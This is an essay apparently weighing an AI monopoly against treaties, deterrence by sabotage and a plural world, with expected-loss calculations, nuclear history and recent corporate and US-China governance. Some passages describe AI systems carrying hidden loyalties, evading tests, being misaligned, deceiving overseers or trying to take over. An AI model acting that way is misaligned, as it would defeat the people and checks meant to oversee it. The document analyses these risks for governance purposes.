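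In chapter extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state can last only if its future leaders still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, the state must let those leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. He therefore sees great danger in any technology that helps to solve this problem of succession, and in any political movement towards world government. A monopoly on general AI could involve both dangers, because its holder would have no rival to keep up with and could use AI to settle the succession.

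80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator might make a regime last by using better medicine to live much longer, or by putting an AI in charge of the army and the police with orders to pursue the same goals forever. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets what it inherits, but a computer can keep several copies of its instructions and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the AI repairs them annually, a majority of three copies will fail in the same year about once in 330,000 years, and a majority of seven about once in 29 billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently.

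This is the central idea in the literature on "lock-in", the permanent fixing of a society's values or institutions. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the most extensive report on it that 80,000 Hours found. They argue that if the world's main economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue a fixed agenda for at least millions of years.

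Storing a dead ruler's instructions perfectly is easier than applying them perfectly, because the AI would have to interpret them in circumstances the ruler never imagined. Keeping identical copies of an ambiguous instruction would not make it clearer. The AI would also have to be aligned with the ruler. Progress in alignment therefore makes P6 easier to accept, because the monopolist's own AI is less likely to kill everyone, but also harder to accept, because a tyrant could rely on that AI forever.

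Estimates of the danger are low but hard to use here. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century, and calls its calculation highly simplified. Both figures include futures in which nobody gets close to ruling the world, whereas P6 is about the chance given that somebody already has a decisive advantage. 80,000 Hours also gives a conditional figure, a 5 per cent chance that a would-be eternal dictator succeeds if success is technically possible. But one reason it gives for the low figure is that the rest of the world would resist, and a decisive advantage is the ability to defeat that resistance. The number for P6 should therefore be higher, though nobody has good grounds for saying how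 much.

### Tyranny, misalignment and decay

A tyrannical holder would be in full control of its AI and use it against everyone else. A well-meaning holder might lose control of its AI because it was misaligned, and the monopoly would then cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The monopoly might also decay. Inspectors might stop looking hard after finding nothing for twenty years, and officials might sell exemptions to their friends. Somebody could then train a general AI in a world where nobody outside the monopoly has practice defending against one.

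Guarding against one of these failures often makes another more likely. Replacing inspectors with AI would slow the decay, because software does not get bored or take bribes, but it would leave fewer people who could notice that the AI was misaligned or refuse a tyrant's orders. Giving many people a veto would make tyranny harder, but it would also give more people access to secrets they could leak and slow the response to a forbidden training run.

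Tyranny and misalignment can also occur together. In the discussion under *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant pointed out that people who attempt a coup with AI have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. People who build a hidden loyalty into an AI take a similar risk, because they have to weaken the tests that would expose the loyalty, and those tests might also have exposed a goal of the AI's own.

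A later leader of the monopoly could be a tyrant even if the founder was not. If the monopoly changes leaders ten times in fifty years, and each change has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant is about 40 per cent. In an ordinary state, a better leader may come later. But if a tyrant can use AI to settle the succession, a better leader may never follow, so the risk of lasting tyranny accumulates with each change.

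### Whether surveillance creates the people it is looking for

Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilisation, as part of the conditions in which a government acts. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that its size depends partly on how people are governed. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilisation to invade.

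Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the residual in this way. He fears a vicious circle: governments expand surveillance to catch dangerous people, the surveillance gradually leads to totalitarian rule, and that rule produces more dangerous people. This would count against P6 even for somebody who cared only about survival, since a harsh monopoly would raise the risk it was meant to lower.

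How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. In the earlier example, defenders stop 99 per cent of about a hundred attempts at catastrophe in a decade, leaving a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If a surveillance state stops 99.9 per cent but doubles the number of attempts, the chance falls to 18 per cent. It would have to create ten times as many attackers to cancel out the benefit. Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent also suggests that moderate changes in the residual's size make little difference.

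The evidence for the effect is thin too. Ćirković's main case is fictional, and in the same novel Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism, not tyranny, has turned against humanity. Aum Shinrikyo recruited in democratic Japan. Ćirković also says that Bostrom does not favour totalitarianism, and that something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

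In the story, Ye does her damage from inside a secret military base that recruited her for her brilliance. That detail is more worrying for a monopolist than the general claim. A monopoly on general AI would need to give brilliant people access to its most dangerous systems, and some of them would have relatives among the people it watched. A few embittered insiders could be more dangerous than thousands of embittered outsiders who cannot get chips.

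### Checks on a holder that nobody can overpower

Locke wanted rulers to be subject to the law, but no court could enforce its judgements against a monopolist with a decisive advantage. An effective check therefore has to work from inside the system that provides the advantage.

Dividing control is one way to do this. Cryptographers can split a digital key into five pieces so that any three, but no fewer, will unlock a system. If five states each held a piece, no single leader could order the AI to attack. But engineers who run the computers every day might copy the AI's weights to a machine that has no lock, or three of the states might conspire against the others. Dividing control works best if each member can also protect itself independently, which five employees in one building cannot do.

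A time limit seems simpler, but the holder might not obey it. The Roman republic appointed dictators for six months to deal with emergencies, and for centuries they gave the power back. The custom broke down when generals had armies that were loyal to them personally. Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar held it for life. An AI monopolist's forces could be more loyal than any legion. Designers could try to build the limit into chips that stop working unless an outside body renews a licence every month, but the holder could use its AI to try to remove the restriction. The ban would also have to continue after the holder's mandate ended, with somebody else ready to take over, because if P3 were still true, lifting the ban would bring back the original danger.

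Outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties and misuse, and publish what they find. That may be enough to stop a project while rivals, voters and courts still have power, but not once the monopoly holder can ignore all of them.

The most promising check is an AI that refuses illegal orders, because its refusal would replace that of the soldiers and civil servants who defeated Kapp. But the holder could retrain the system or change the law. Somebody would have to protect the training process, perhaps by splitting the keys to it among several people, so that no one person could alter what the AI refuses to do.

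This check also conflicts with the plan for gaining the monopoly, because a law-abiding AI would refuse to carry out most pivotal acts, such as destroying other countries' chips. A developer that wanted such an act carried out would have to build an AI willing to break the law for a good cause, and then rely on the AI, or on the people instructing it, to recognise one. A ban with Security Council authority would avoid this conflict, so the legal route has a practical advantage as well as a moral one.

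### One company's attempt to bind itself

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 describes a real attempt to limit who controls a powerful AI developer. The company has no monopoly, and its rules deal with ordinary corporate power, but they include versions of several of the checks above.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares in Anthropic. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has one, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the other share, which lets it elect a majority of the board and has no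 expiry date.

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it chooses four of the seven directors. The founders in effect choose the other three through their share. They cannot appoint a majority alone, but their directors need only one of the trust's directors to side with them to form one. The founders' voting power also ends as they leave and cannot pass to a long line of heirs, which deals with part of Caplan's problem of succession.

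The trust is also subject to a check, which covers one designated director among its four, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the employees vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. She is also a co-founder, so the founders have some influence over a seat that belongs to the trust.

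The trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped to choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot examine the whole arrangement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter in force shortly before the filing that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the private agreement.

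Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against profit. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that good (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A board that sincerely believed the world needed an AI monopoly might count seizing one as a public benefit.

A clear legal power can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the dispute was about a breakdown of trust, not safety. Still, the episode complicates the story of Kapp, because the employees' refusal to cooperate defeated the people whose job was to oversee the leader.

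Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI has since given a safety committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model. That protects the public from a dangerous product, but does not by itself stop the company's leaders from using an unreleased model. Davidson and colleagues describe such exclusive access as one way to a coup. All these arrangements set rules for who may give orders to the company. A developer with a decisive advantage could break those rules unless the AI itself, or the people who controlled access to it, enforced them.

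### Putting numbers on the two dangers

Since no check is reliable, judging P6 requires comparing risks. We can count a catastrophe as a loss of 1 and a free, safe future as a loss of 0. If a multipolar world, in which many independent actors have general AI, ends in catastrophe with probability 0.5, its expected loss is 0.5.

Suppose a monopoly fails to prevent catastrophe with probability 0.2, either because its AI is misaligned or because its control decays. If it succeeds, its holder becomes a tyrant with probability 0.3, and tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.32, so the monopoly is better. If tyranny instead has a probability of 0.5 and is as bad as catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the monopoly is worse.

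| Chance of tyranny | Loss if it happens | Expected loss from monopoly | Better than 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | No |

With these figures, making tyranny either more likely or worse does not change which option is better, but making it both more likely and worse does. The two options are equally bad when the chance of tyranny multiplied by its loss is 0.375. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction should therefore accept the monopoly only if the chance of tyranny is below 37.5 per cent.

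The result is just as sensitive to the 0.2. With the 1 per cent yearly risk of breakdown used earlier, the ban has a 20 per cent chance of failing within about 22 years and about a 40 per cent chance within fifty. If every breakdown leads to catastrophe, the fifty-year figure raises the expected loss in the first row from 0.32 to 0.49. A fair comparison would also have to cover fifty years of the multipolar world, where the danger might fall over that time if defences improved, or rise if they did not.

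The figures leave out the chance that a multipolar world avoids catastrophe but one of its many actors uses general AI to build a tyranny. If tyranny were as likely in a multipolar world that avoided catastrophe as it is under a monopoly, with the same loss of 0.5, the expected loss of the multipolar world would rise from 0.5 to 0.575.

The comparison also leaves out the risk that an attempt to establish a monopoly fails. Suppose a failed attempt provokes a war and leaves a multipolar world with a 0.7 chance of catastrophe. If the attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.47, which is only slightly better than not trying. If the chance of success is below 53 per cent, trying is worse than not trying, even if P6 is true.

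### What permanence does to the comparison

The loss from tyranny is the figure people disagree about most, largely because they disagree about how long the tyranny would last. Someone who counts all future generations might expect humanity to last a million years if it avoids extinction. A terrible century would then take up one ten-thousandth of that time, a loss of about 0.0001. A tyranny that never ended could be a loss of nearly 1, or more than 1 if life under it were worse than not existing. Between those extremes, the expected loss is roughly the chance that the tyranny is permanent, so a loss of 0.5 means an even chance that it never ends.

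On this view, if tyranny has a probability of 0.5, the monopoly is worse only if the tyranny has more than a 75 per cent chance of being permanent. People who expect dictators to keep dying and their successors to keep quarrelling will think the chance of permanence is far lower than that. Those who expect an AI to carry out a dead ruler's orders indefinitely may think 75 per cent is about right. The two groups can agree about everything that will happen in the next fifty years and still give opposite answers on P6.

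To somebody who cares mainly about people alive today, the eventual end of a tyranny is little comfort, because even one that lasts only a century could take up the rest of those people's lives. The comparison then depends on how much worse it is to be killed than to live under a dictator. Most people who have lived under dictators have preferred to go on living, which suggests that the loss from tyranny is well below 1 and favours the monopoly.

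The comparison changes again if civilisation can recover from the catastrophe, as it could after a disaster at Bostrom's threshold for devastation. To somebody who counts future generations, a permanent tyranny might then be ten times as bad as the catastrophe, or worse. If it is ten times as bad and the other figures stay the same, the monopoly is better only when the chance of permanent tyranny is below about 4 per cent.

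## Whether control could rest on agreement

According to P4, only an actor with a decisive advantage can stop others from building general AI. But states have limited dangerous technologies by agreement before, even when they were rivals that could not have conquered each other. If they could do the same with general AI, P4 would be false, and nobody would have to choose between monopoly and catastrophe.

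### From a victor's terms to an open treaty

Agreements differ in how much they depend on force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in which a coalition led by the United States wins the race and then makes an offer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would have America make the offer once it was clear that it was going to win. America would promise China and others not to interfere in their affairs, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a ban on its spread. The losing countries would sign because they could not expect a better deal. Amadori and colleagues note that people who hold this view don't confidently predict that the coalition will win.

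A club of AI powers would depend less on victory. The obvious members are the United States and China, neither of which can defeat the other without unbearable losses. They could restrain each other through inspections or threats, and together put pressure on everyone else. A treaty body open to all states, with rules that bind even its largest members, would depend on victory less still. Critch's pivotal process, in which several states and companies each supply part of the means of control, would fall between the club and the treaty body.

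Whether the other members could stop the strongest one if it broke the rules is a better test of monopoly than the number of signatures, since every state on Earth might sign a victor's treaty. Under Aschenbrenner's plan they could not, so the coalition would hold a monopoly however it negotiated. In a club of two equals, each could stop the other, so the club would not be a monopoly. A small country outside the club might not notice the difference, because to it the two members would be a cartel, forbidding what a single power would have forbidden. But according to P4, restraint requires somebody who can overcome all rivals, and a club of equals has no such member.

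### The bomb after 1945

Scientists called for international control of nuclear weapons before anyone had used one. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, set up a commission to deal with the problems raised by atomic energy.

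The American plan began as a report that a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal wrote for Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of the ideas. The group did not believe that inspection alone would work, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. A state that seized the ones on its territory would still need many months to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

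Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators, with no great-power veto to protect them. The United States would give up its own bombs only when the system was working. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. To the Soviet government, Baruch's plan meant opening its territory to inspectors and trusting a UN majority friendly to the United States, while America kept the bomb. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no chance of passing the Security Council. Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945.

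The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. No state has come closer to the position P5 describes, yet it did not stop anyone else from building the bomb. A few people argued for preventive war, but the government never attempted it. The country had at most a few dozen bombs in 1947, the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. The government also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

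Britain, France and China followed, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together, did much to limit the spread. Under the treaty, five states kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other signatories gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections and got access to civilian nuclear technology.

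This history counts against P4. The United States and the Soviet Union kept most of the world from building nuclear weapons, although neither had a decisive advantage or could disarm the other. They relied on pressure as well as consent, as a club would, even though the treaty they sponsored was open to all states. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon their weapons programmes.

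The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the number of nuclear states to nine, but a ban on general AI may have to keep the number lower. Nine careful states with general AI would add little risk unless the known training method produces misaligned systems, in which case nine could be as deadly as ten thousand groups.

### What scarce uranium made possible

Secrecy explains little of this restraint. The American government published a general account of the bomb project within a week of Hiroshima. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public sources. In less than three years they had a design that experts judged workable.

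The material for a nuclear bomb is hard to get. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so even a perfect process would need about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium. The rest is chemically almost identical, and separating the two takes a large, specialised plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

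Scarcity helped the treaty in several ways. It limited the possible builders to states, which have territory, trade and alliances to lose. It gave inspectors material they could weigh and compare with a plant's records. It also gave governments time. The treaty came 23 years after the first bomb and was not too late, because knowing how to build a bomb still wasn't enough to build one. Even so, inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s missed a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people.

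Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, since states that control the chips can negotiate over them and keep them from terrorists. The comparison works well while a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips, although chips, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can be used again to train more systems, and anyone can copy the result. If ten chips are enough, general AI resembles a bomb that needs no enriched uranium. The world would have the equivalent of the Livermore design, and the materials would already be in offices and universities. States would therefore have to agree on general AI before anyone learned how to train it cheaply, whereas they could still negotiate over the bomb after it was widely known how to make one.

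### MIRI's scenarios and its draft treaty

MIRI has worked out the treaty option in most detail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one they favour, states first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical means to stop AI development, and later use it to halt development. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want humanity to be able to stop. In a "US national project", the American government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. "Light-touch" resembles the present, with private companies and little regulation. Under "threat of sabotage", states hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's own ratings of the risks.

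| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threat of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

These judgements come from people who want a halt. The low ratings for misuse also depend on training being expensive. A national project can keep terrorists away from its own system, but that does little good if they can train another on ten chips.

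The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues turns the favoured scenario into rules. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, including several trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed principles from the nuclear treaty and the ban on chemical weapons.

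The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings is meant to enforce these thresholds. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could easily train a banned model of the present kind in secret. But they would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring begins, in 18 days. Byrnes's guess for a brain-like system, 2 × 10²², is only twice that level. If researchers made the method three times more efficient each year, the computation required would fall below the monitoring level within eight months, and anybody could then train general AI without asking permission.

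The thresholds would therefore do little to stop a low-compute method, so the agreement would have to rely on its restrictions on research. Inspectors would check that approved runs use only methods on an agreed list, so a developer could not test a new algorithm in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, and research on other approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They admit that those other approaches would probably need far less compute, and that the agreement would not survive if one of them succeeded.

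So the treaty has to be in force first. Scher and colleagues would want it quickly even if training stayed expensive, because policing the use of a dangerous model once it exists is much more intrusive than preventing its training.

The treaty also has to reach beyond the United States and China, its two main sponsors. Its proponents estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their plan is to offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, then refuse them chips, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt their projects by other means. The treaty would work much like a monopoly toward those states, but it would rest on agreement between the United States and China, with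 each using its own intelligence services to check on the other.

### Restraint by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks great powers can restrain each other without a treaty, as do his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals have a reason to stop it, because they will be at its mercy if it succeeds and may die with everybody else if it loses control of its AI. They might begin by secretly corrupting its training runs and end by bombing its data centres, and a government that expects this will not make the attempt.

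Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists and that states should make it more stable. Governments would tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Alongside deterrence, they want all states to cooperate to keep powerful AI from terrorists. Officials would track chips from sale to scrapping, perhaps using features that report a chip's location. Developers would guard their models' weights and train the models to refuse dangerous requests.

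If this worked, it would be a clear counterexample to P4, since several states would prevent dangerous building and none would be supreme. It would also make P5 harder to satisfy, because the project most likely to provoke sabotage is the one that seeks a monopoly. The earlier objections remain, such as how hard it is to hit hundreds of targets and to know when to strike. Barnett and Scher add that security at the projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for foreign governments to see inside and do damage. That range is narrow, and a spy who can corrupt a training run may also be able to steal the model.

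The scheme also requires projects that rivals can find and sabotage. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and disrupt today's largest projects, which use many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. If ten chips were enough, a government could run a hundred projects in ordinary offices, and its rivals would not know which offices to target. Small anonymous developers would be even harder to deter, because people who don't expect to be identified have little reason to fear a threat.

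Mutual sabotage can wait until the method is known if the method needs a large data centre, whereas the draft treaty has to begin earlier. If the method is cheap, sabotage would not help much even if it started early, because before the discovery states could attack only laboratories, without knowing which one mattered. Attacks on the largest projects might even push researchers towards methods that need fewer chips.

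### One project for everybody

States could also build general AI together. They would pool their chips and researchers in one project, as European countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and forbid all other projects. No member would have to fear that another was about to build general AI first, so the project could spend years testing its system. The project's results would belong to all the members.

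This is close to what Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed for uranium. Their authority would have had a literal monopoly on running dangerous plants, but its members would have owned it jointly, and it could not have conquered them because it made no bombs. A project that built general AI might be able to conquer its members. If the test is whether the others could stop the strongest party, the arrangement would begin as an agreement and could become a monopoly once the system worked. Whether it did would depend on who could give the system orders, and on whether the members had divided that power well enough that no group of them could take over the rest.

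Scher and colleagues object to starting with a joint international project because an international body would know no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. They would allow one only after a long halt, once the alignment problem looked solved. A joint project would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would still have to solve alignment before building a superintelligence.

While training is expensive, the project needs much the same inspections as the treaty, to check that no member is running a second project at home. Cheap training would also create a problem inside the project, because researchers from many countries would learn the method and any of them could take it home. If fifty people knew enough to reproduce it and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 40 per cent. The project could divide the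 knowledge among separate teams, but the Manhattan Project did that and still leaked.

Still, a joint project is the only one of these proposals that could help after someone discovers a cheap method, provided the discoverer is a member and the method stays secret. The project could use its own general AI to help governments find forbidden training runs, in searches those governments had agreed to. A state that made the discovery alone would have less reason to share it. The United States did offer to share control of atomic energy in 1946, but on terms that left it with the only bombs until the plan's last stage.

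### What a decisive advantage would add

Cheap training would cause a monopolist most of the same trouble that makes agreement look hopeless. Under a treaty, each government could search its own territory under its own laws. If 190 governments each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of missing a dangerous project, the chance that at least one would miss one in a given year would be 85 per cent. If each government's chance were 0.1 per cent, the combined chance would still be 17 per cent. A monopolist would have to search the same buildings, perhaps with better AI but with less local help.

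A decisive advantage matters most when a government refuses to join a treaty or cheats on it. Treaty members can impose sanctions on a nuclear-armed state, but they can't force their way into its laboratories without risking a nuclear war. An actor that could overcome every rival could force its way in without that risk. P4 therefore depends largely on whether some capable state would refuse to join or cheat, and whether the others could deter it.

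Suppose a secret project is worth 10 to a government if nobody discovers it, but the government loses 5 through sanctions and sabotage if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *d*, the government expects to gain from cheating when 10 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 5 × *d*, which means when *d* is below two thirds. Other states might well have a higher chance than that of discovering a project that needs a giant data centre. But if ten chips are enough and the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 90 to deter the same government, and few penalties short of war are that large.

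These figures are for a government that sees general AI as a prize. A government that thought its own project would probably kill its people would not want to cheat, and would have good reason to help find anyone who did. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore do more for a treaty than improving inspections, especially if training is cheap. But persuasion is less useful against private groups, because one unpersuaded group in ten thousand may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

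As long as training needs thousands of chips, P4 looks false. States have managed a comparable task before, but they lack the will to do it now. If ten chips are enough and the method is public, an agreement would probably fail, but even an actor with a decisive advantage might then fail to enforce a ban.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have agreed to talk about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May that their governments should hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

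Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the outcome. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has two commitments on AI: a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, but it puts the next exchange "by" November and replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese list does not use that name, although the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

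Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs at the summit and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though it would cover crises in general.

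In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI and set up the direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met there, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

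Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public positions differed, as the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent described the most specific promise in a television interview the next day. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he first said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said, more narrowly, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An AI that chose targets on its own in a small skirmish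 would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The report quotes only Bessent and no agreed text, so it is unclear which version the leaders accepted. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Even the broader promise covers only how armed forces use AI and leaves everyone free to build it. The September texts also set no limits on chips, training runs or research. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

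Scher and colleagues' staged plan begins with confidence-building and transparency, so a working incident channel could be a first step towards a treaty. The channel could also prevent a war if one government mistook the other's runaway AI for an attack. But the nuclear powers had more than two decades between the first bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and if training becomes cheap, a treaty on general AI signed after the discovery will probably be too late.

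## Whether a world of many general AIs could be made safe

If a treaty comes too late, thousands of people will have general AI and nobody will be able to take it from them. According to P3, defence cannot keep pace in such a world, so somebody has to stop people from building general AI. But the strength of defence depends partly on how much people spend on it and how early they start. If they could make it strong enough to keep pace, P3 would be false, and the world would need neither a monopolist nor a treaty.

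### The case for plurality

Some people would prefer a world of many AIs even to a well-meant monopoly. The technology writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, where safety depends on one superintelligence and on the trustworthiness of whoever built it first, with a "Plural" one, where nearly everyone has powerful AI, which makes society more resilient. He expects accidents and crimes in the plural world, as happened with the printing press and the internet. But he says more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so he puts the burden of proof on people who want a singleton.

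A reader answered that diversity is not automatically good, and gave the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The historical argument has a gap here, because plural societies did well in centuries when no small group could kill everybody, and P3 is about a time when some can. History also cannot provide evidence about a disaster that happens only once. Putting the burden of proof on one side makes most sense when people can try the freer option and change course if it goes badly, but a plural world would be about as hard to undo as a monopoly.

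*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, makes the more modest claim that people have examined the dangers of many AIs more closely than the dangers of one. One danger it sees in a single AI is that one organisation would do less testing than a whole industry and its users, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. The essay concedes that biological weapons could spread in a multipolar world and that AI systems might keep trying to take over.

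It focuses mainly on what people could build to make such a world safer. One example is seL4, a small operating system core that lets each component use only the memory and functions it has explicit permission for. Mathematical proofs show that this isolation holds, and vehicles and other autonomous systems running seL4 withstood hackers in a test by the American military research agency DARPA. An AI that broke into one part of such a system would not automatically control the rest.

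### Building the defences first

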